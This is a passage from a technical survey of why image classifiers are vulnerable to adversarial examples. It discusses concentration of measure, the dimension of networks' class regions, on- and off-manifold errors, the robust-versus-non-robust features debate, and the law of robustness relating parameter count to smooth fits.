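Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure means that probability is spread widely enough to be near everything. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a clearer word, "localized". Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. But if each class has its own region and rarely falls within 2ε of another's, a robust classifier exists. The proof does not provide a practical way to train one.

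In one example, a class occupies a small cap on a sphere, with distances from the cap's centre spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded at the centre, so Shafahi's theorem for spheres gives no guarantee. A flat cut along the cap's edge separates the classes, and a change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class across it.

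Researchers have also measured concentration in real datasets. A limit like Mahloujifar's on the distance to the nearest error must hold for every possible set of errors, so a single set that is far from most images shows that the limit is weak. Gilmer and colleagues constructed one for MNIST by finding the direction in which the digits vary most and taking the 1% of images farthest along it. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an estimated average distance of 1.3. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with an error rate of 1.4%, the estimate was 5.0. Both estimates come from attacks, which can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be smaller. The ordinary network's errors were therefore much closer than the geometry of the digits requires.

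*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this into a general method that searches for the set of errors that comes within ε of the fewest images. On CIFAR-10, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best set it found came within that distance of 18.1% of images. By searching among half-spaces, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reduced this to 6.3%. Concentration would therefore allow a robust accuracy of more than 93%, while one of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied reached 71.07%. The comparison is imperfect because training may never produce a network with such conveniently placed errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels, which concentration ignores. Even so, these measurements are strong evidence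 that concentration of measure explains only a small part of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

The number of dimensions alone is also a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that this multiplies the best achievable ℓ2 robustness by exactly b, the same factor by which it increases the image's ℓ2 norm. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool on the larger digits, but adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. CIFAR-10 images were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, although both have about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers their probability density and tightens the theorem's limit on robustness.

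Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a closer test on natural images. They shrank high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. As the resolution rose, each class became more localized, and its share of the space shrank exponentially. That undermines the assumptions of the inevitability theorems. Yet adversarial examples became easier to make, for both ordinary and robust networks. High dimension clearly matters in practice, but the usual theorems do not explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the interaction between geometry and data or the architecture of the networks.

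### The set of images that a network assigns to a class

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the dimension that matters is neither that of the image space nor that of the data. It is the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. For a network that recognizes cats, this set contains many photographs of cats, but it also contains every patch of static that the network is at least 90% sure is a cat. If the set fills most of the available directions, they argue, any image of a dog or a truck must be close to it.

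To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it to raise the probability of the chosen class, moving any pixel value that leaves the valid range back into it. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They estimate the set's dimension from up to a million such samples in two ways.

The first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

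(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If ten directions share all the variance equally, the ratio is 10. If every direction has the same variance, it is D.

The second estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. On a surface of dimension d, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. When d is 20, the second neighbour is at least 10% farther away for about 15% of samples. When d is 500, this almost never happens. The estimate is a lower bound for high-dimensional sets, because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d.

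For a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the photographs in each class, the two estimates were about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, and a prompt of random letters produced a set with about the same dimension as the prompt "a photo of a bedroom" did.

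Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets. For the most robust, the participation ratio was about 250 and the neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the figures for photographs. Random noise also had to be changed more to reach a lower-dimensional set, with the squared ℓ2 distance rising from near zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and their samples resembled those animals.

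A simple model relates dimension to distance. Let the set be a filled ellipsoid of dimension d with its centre at a random point in the cube. For another random point, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each direction. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so each of these contributes its full 1/6, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers about R of that distance. In their simulations, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 at full dimension.

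### What the dimension estimates show

The formula depends on size as well as dimension, so a full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 is still at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a single point. The model also predicts longer distances than those of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while the usual ℓ∞ limit allows perturbations of length at most 1.74.

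The sampling method causes a more serious problem. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the figure for the conventional network. This is expected if a tiny change to a noise image is enough to make the network confident that it shows a cat, since the samples are then still essentially noise. The result does show that confident answers lie close to almost any noise image, but that is a form of adversarial vulnerability, not an independent explanation of it. With a robust network, the search must move farther from the noise, which by itself can lower the measured dimension. The sampling method may therefore account for part of the correlation between dimension, distance and robustness.

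The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe only the pictures that people happen to take. Salvatore and colleagues did not sample the full set of images that people would confidently call cats in the way they sampled the networks' sets. A photograph of a cat with faint static added is still obviously a cat, so that full set extends a little way in every direction and, strictly speaking, has all 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of any non-empty set that a continuous network defines by a probability above 0.9.

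The fixed threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Conventional networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on those they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore includes many ordinary test images for a conventional network, but only images with unusually high confidence for a robust one. That alone could make the robust networks' sets smaller and more distant. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on test images would show how much of the trend remains.

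A correlation across 18 networks also does not establish which factor causes the other. None of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets, so adversarial training could have increased robustness and reduced the dimension as a side effect. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust while some of its sets remain almost full-dimensional by this measure. Training networks for low dimension alone would directly test whether it makes them robust.

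Some evidence comes from real images rather than noise. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurements from photographs, the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) used a different method on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They found the shortest change that altered the network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between them too. The changes became noticeable after about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only after about the 50th for the conventional one. Adversarial examples therefore occupy large, continuous regions around real images, though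 50 directions is far fewer than 3,060.

### On or off the data manifold

Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so researchers often picture them as lying on or near a curved surface, the data manifold. One hypothesis is that networks are accurate on this surface and fail only when an attack moves an input off it, because they were not trained on inputs there. The spheres experiment is a counterexample, since the attack found errors on the data manifold itself. But each sphere has 499 dimensions, only one fewer than the space around it, so it is a poor model of photographs.

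In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) looked for image classifier errors both on and off the data manifold. They used synthetic letters, for which the manifold is known exactly, and generative models of real images. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold, but attacks restricted to the manifold also succeeded. They argued that on-manifold examples are test errors, which better generalization reduces, and that resistance to ordinary attacks is a separate property.

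Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) focused on off-manifold adversarial examples in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They proposed that training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole image manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary then goes straight off the manifold. This would explain why adversarial changes are so small and why they look like noise instead of features of another class. In their account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. Researchers have now proved that trained two-layer networks have such off-manifold examples when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

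Fawzi and colleagues had already measured both distances on CIFAR-10, taking the manifold to be the set of images that a generator with 100 inputs can produce. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have a neighbor that is classified differently, as a percentage of the typical length of an image.

| Network | Staying on the manifold | Any direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
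| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

The networks are vulnerable both on and off the manifold. On the conventional networks, attacks that can leave the manifold are 20 to 30 times shorter than attacks confined to it, which is consistent with the dimpled model. Adversarial training increased the off-manifold distance tenfold but the on-manifold distance by only about 40%, which also fits the idea that it deepens the dimples. But the on-manifold distances are under 1% of an image's length, while Fawzi's theorem would allow up to 10%, so errors on the manifold need an explanation too. These figures depend on the generator, which only approximates the real distribution of photographs.

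The disagreement is therefore partly about which errors an explanation should cover. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally separates the questions. It uses one set of quantities for how many points on the manifold are vulnerable at a given budget, and another for whether a particular attack can reach the boundary through the surrounding space.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that off-manifold weakness can be removed in principle by replacing each image with the nearest image on the manifold before classifying it. The resulting classifier gives the same answers on the manifold, and its robustness in every direction is at least half its on-manifold robustness. For the conventional Wide ResNet, this would increase the distance in the table from 0.020% to about 0.3%. In practice, the method needs an accurate model of the manifold and a reliable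 way to find the nearest point on it. PixelDefend, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues largely defeated, relied on a similar idea.

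## Predictive patterns that people do not see

If the geometry of photographs makes only a small part of networks' vulnerability unavoidable, the rest may come from what the photographs contain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain faint patterns that predict the labels of both training images and new ones. People do not notice these patterns, but networks learn them because ordinary training rewards any signal that improves accuracy. An attacker can reverse the patterns with a change too small to see.

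### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

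A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct class on average, but an attacker can make that correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose a visible pattern has strength 1 in every cat picture and −1 in every dog picture, while a faint one has strength 0.05 in cats and −0.05 in dogs. After scaling, both have a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. An attacker who can change either strength by 0.1 lowers the visible pattern's usefulness to 0.9 and the faint pattern's to −1. Nothing in ordinary training favors the visible pattern, but adversarial training does favor it because its loss includes the attacker's change.

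Ilyas and colleagues worked this out exactly for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Ordinary training gives a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Take two coordinates with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.0025. Used alone, the first gives the right class 84% of the time and the second 98%, and their weights are 1 and 40. Shifting the second coordinate by 0.2 reverses what it indicates. For small budgets, robust training replaces Σ with approximately

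½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the budget. At 1/λ = 0.1, both weights are about 0.85. The boundary has the same tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, but here it comes from a direction that predicts the label on new data, so collecting more data would not remove it.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

To test the idea on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations g(x) in its last hidden layer for each training image x. Then they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimize

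‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.

They gave the result, x_r, the label of x. Any feature that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the randomly chosen image, so it should not help predict the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way, using a conventionally trained network. They then trained new networks on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

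| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | Under ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the conventional network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network, so the data must play some role. But this network is far less robust than the one whose features it learned from. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 0.87. A network trained on rebuilt images kept only 12.37% accuracy under this attack. They concluded that filtering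 the data is not enough and that the model must be addressed too.

### Mislabelled images that teach the right classes

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a conventional network and chose a target class t for every training image. They used PGD to find a change of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that made the network classify the image as t, and stored the altered image with t as its label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this collection and tested that network on unaltered images with correct labels.

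In one version, the target class t was random. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so pictures of cats were labeled "deer" and pictures of deer were labeled "dog". The new network's test accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones, while guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

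With shifted targets, a network that learned from the visible content of the training images would call a real deer a dog and get almost every test image wrong. Yet the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. The training set linked the label "deer" to real deer only through the perturbations added to the pictures of cats, so those perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures of deer. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%.

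This is hard to explain if adversarial examples only exploit accidents of one network's training, because a network trained on such accidents would do badly on new images.

### Leakage and learning from mistakes

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), found a flaw in the version with random targets. The visible content of those images starts out unrelated to the labels, but an attack towards "deer" may make an image very slightly more deer-like in ways a person could in principle see. A network can learn this faint correlation and then apply it to real deer, where the same features are much stronger.

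To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81%, below chance, after training on the shifted version. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the paper's result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, which makes the leak more serious. The leak does not affect the shifted version, where visible features still strongly indicate the original class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this concern was one of their main reasons for creating that version.

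Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations are not necessary. A network can learn to classify correctly from unaltered images that all have wrong labels, if the labels are another model's errors. For example, if a model mistakes a horse in a green field for a frog, a new network can learn from that error that green suggests frogs, which is often true. On this view, the new network in the original experiment was copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copied features, but pointed out that this could only help on the test set if the features were useful on real images.

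### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network almost nothing about the true classes. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten others, fᵢ, trained for the same task from different random starting weights. Instead of minimizing only f's loss on the target class, the attack minimizes

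L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

so it looks for a change that fools f while the other ten still give the correct answer y.

At the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 98.6% of these examples fooled f, but only 0.8% made a newly trained network give the target class. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A new network trained on PGD examples gave the true class for 23.7% of test images. One trained on the new kind did so for only 2.5% and gave the shifted class for 75.9%.

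Even the PGD result was weaker than the original, because the network predicted the shifted class more often (40.4%) than the true one. With an ℓ2 attack of size 2.5, it predicted the true class more often (33.2%) than the shifted one (27.3%). How much a network relies on the hidden patterns rather than the visible ones therefore depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran then trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training examples, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter this network's answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was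 robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing other faults will not remove those examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the distinction explicit, calling examples that do not directly use features of the data "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from features that share directions inside the network.

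The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Goh (2019) showed this in a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although everything predictive in it is robust. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition needs refining, but the experiment with shifted labels rules out Goh's mixtures as an explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part, so the predictive part would still show a cat under the label "deer", and the new network would learn the wrong classes.

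### Learning from perturbations and transfer

If two networks rely on the same fragile patterns, a change that fools one by reversing those patterns should also fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. Separately, they trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled it. Architectures that were more accurate after training on the shifted-label images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks.

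Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture's general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both figures. Nakkiran's examples provide a stronger test because the perturbations vary while the architecture stays fixed. These examples hardly transferred, and networks trained on them learned almost nothing. Engstrom and colleagues reported that these results fell on the same trend line as those for the five architectures.

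### Other learning methods and other images

Li and colleagues argued that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of learning. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from the features of a conventional network and from those of a robust one, then trained networks on the images by three methods that do not use labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
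- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs, this time with labels, to see what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained from original images. The lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to supervised learning. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when they shared an architecture.

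The test puts non-robust features at a disadvantage because each rebuilt image still looks mostly like the random picture it started from, which is unrelated to its label. A method that learns without labels will concentrate on that picture and may never pick up the faint pattern that matches the label. The low ratio shows that these methods make little use of such patterns, but the patterns can still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues meant by "useful".

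*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images from MedMNIST, and networks trained on the relabelled images again beat chance on unaltered ones. Non-robust features can also mislead, because a pattern that predicts the label on average can still be wrong on a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) found that this happens to conventional networks on some unaltered photographs, and that robust networks do better on them.

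### One strong feature and many weak ones

If non-robust features help on ordinary images, a network that doesn't use them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this loss is unavoidable in a simple example. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, also 1 or −1, equals y with probability p = 0.95. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

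Suppose there are d = 10,000 weak features, each with mean ηy, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to reverse the sign of the strong feature.

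The theorem covers every possible classifier for this data. If its error rate on ordinary inputs is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p) = 19δ.

To see why, let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then δ = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂. Shifting the weak features by 2η makes them look exactly like those of the opposite class, so an attacked input whose strong feature is right looks like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would misclassify that ordinary input, which happens with probability e₂. By the same reasoning, it classifies the remaining attacked inputs correctly with probability e₁. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁, which is at most pδ/(1 − p).

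A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. More data or a better training method cannot raise these limits, because they come from the distribution itself. But this proves only that such distributions exist. Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on real images were consistent with a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy when they used the full training sets, though it sometimes improved it when they used few training images, especially on MNIST.

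### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that this trade-off is not inevitable because image classes are well separated. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Attack budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
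|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every case, the distance is more than twice the budget.

Such separation means that a robust classifier exists, as in Pal and colleagues' result. If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is robust to any change smaller than r. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so after such a change it is still closest to its own class. For the CIFAR-10 images measured, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. By contrast, the classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' example, and the attacker can move the weak features of one class exactly onto those of the other. Yang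 and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, but no training set contains them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that images nobody has collected could include closer pairs than those in the dataset. The training images also cannot stand in for the full classes, because a test image that is far from all training images of other classes may be just as far from those of its own.

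In practice the trade-off remained. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.81% to 83.51%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 43.51%. The adversarially trained network was about 93% accurate under attack on its training images, so its main problem was generalizing to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped some methods. The network that did best under attack with dropout reached 52.32%, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 84.69%, still about nine points below the conventional network's.

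A theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows why learning algorithms can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. It describes a family of classification tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. Yet any algorithm that learns from a limited training set has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family. In every task, the sign of one fragile feature gives the label, so perfect ordinary accuracy is easy to reach. The label also follows from the signs of several robust features, but by a rule that differs from task to task. A robust classifier needs that rule, and a limited training set shows the correct label only for the combinations of signs it contains.

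## How many parameters a smooth fit to noisy data needs

A network can also fail to be robust because it is too small. Fitting a function through n data points generally takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a smooth fit, meaning one with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, needs about nd parameters when the data have d dimensions and noisy labels.

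### The law of robustness

The training data are n independent pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each input has d coordinates and each label lies between −1 and 1. The labels are partly random, so even the best possible prediction has a mean squared error of σ². A model fits the data "below the noise level" if its training error is at most σ² − ε, which requires fitting some of the noise. Here ε is the margin of overfitting, not a perturbation budget.

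The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model comes from a class with p real parameters, and small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the output. The parameters have a bounded size, which may grow polynomially with n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a concentration property defined below, or come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
- The noise level σ² is greater than zero.
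- The sample is large compared with 1/ε², and d is large compared with L²σ²/ε², where L is the Lipschitz constant in question.

With high probability over the training data, every model in the class that fits below the noise level then satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Since σ is at most 1, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε√(nd/p), the form that later papers usually quote. The bound covers all models in the class at once, so it holds for any training method. Training can escape it only by stopping before the error falls below the noise level. The noise is essential to the theorem, because a very small class could fit noiseless labels smoothly if it happened to contain the right rule.

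Isoperimetry is a form of concentration of measure. It requires that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. The values of f therefore typically lie within about L√(c/d) of their mean. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 satisfy this with c = 1, and uniform points on a sphere satisfy it with a similar constant. In 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 1 varies by only about 0.018 from one random input to the next. To output 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, it has to be much steeper.

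### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Suppose the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and we choose a function f before drawing the data. To fit perfectly, f must equal 1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the rest. These values are 2 apart, so at least one of them is at least 1 away from the mean of f. By isoperimetry, f takes that value on a random input with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)). A perfect fit requires this on about n/2 independent inputs, which has probability at most roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

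A class with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but functions with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal outputs. A grid of about eᵖ functions, again ignoring logarithms in the exponent, comes close to every function in the class. The probability that any of them fits is at most the number of functions times the probability for each:

exp( p − nd/L² ).

This is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

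For an approximate fit, write each label as yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + zᵢ, where g is the average label for that input and z is the noise. The training error is then

average of zᵢ² + 2 × average of zᵢ(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)) + average of (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))².

The first term is close to σ², the noise is uncorrelated with g, and the last term cannot be negative. An error of σ² − ε therefore requires f to correlate with the noise, with the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) at least ε/4. For a function chosen in advance, this average is typically about σL/√(nd) in size, so a smooth function very rarely reaches ε/4. Counting the functions in the class completes the proof as before.

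The bound is essentially the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart, so a function with a separate smooth bump of height yᵢ around each one can fit every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Specifying this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, which are the coordinates and labels of the training points. With fewer parameters, the same construction works after projecting the points onto p/n dimensions, but the projection brings them closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(nd/p).

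The limit on parameter size also matters, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode any dataset. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of 2ᵈ/100 random labels. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^(3/2), while the law would require one that grows exponentially with d. The law still holds for a large network compressed so that only s of its p parameters are non-zero, with s log p replacing p in the bound.

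### What the law suggests for images

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd, the law's estimate of the parameters needed for a smooth fit, is about 154 million. Fitting the labels at all takes about 50,000. But photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. If their effective dimension is 20, roughly the nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10, the figure falls to one million. The law holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d for data on certain positively curved surfaces, but nobody has shown that photographs lie on such a surface.

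These figures also set all unknown constants to 1. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives an explicit version:

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) · √( nd/(cQ) ),

where Q is p times a logarithm that is never below 3.87, plus a small term. For CIFAR-10, even with the full 3,072 dimensions, ε = 1 and c = 1, this bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The theorem therefore establishes how the required size grows with n and d, but it does not prove that a smooth fit to CIFAR-10 takes millions of parameters.

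Bubeck and Sellke compared the scaling law with MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison "highly speculative". Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law suggests that one to ten million parameters are needed. That range includes the three million observed, while the number of training images is only 60,000.

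They estimated that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had at most about a billion in 2021, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. The estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a measurement of about 40, which would lower the estimate to 560 million parameters, and the largest networks of 2021 would then already have been large enough.

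The law's theorem concerns training error and the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, measured in ℓ2, whereas the MNIST experiments measured accuracy on test images attacked within an ℓ∞ budget. A network could be steep far from any image and still resist attacks on real ones.

### The two-layer conjecture

The general theorem grew out of a narrower conjecture by Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj. They proposed that a network with one hidden layer of m units, fitted to n random labels, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights are. Such a network has about md parameters, so this bound matches the general theorem's √(nd/p). A smooth fit would therefore need about one hidden unit per data point. The 2021 theorem proved the conjecture for weights of polynomial size but left it open for weights of unlimited size.

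In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture for all continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. For ReLU networks the bound is

Lip(f) ≥ c · ε · √( n / (m log(Cmnd/ε)) ),

where c and C are constants and m stands for the number of units plus one. The inputs must be Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions.

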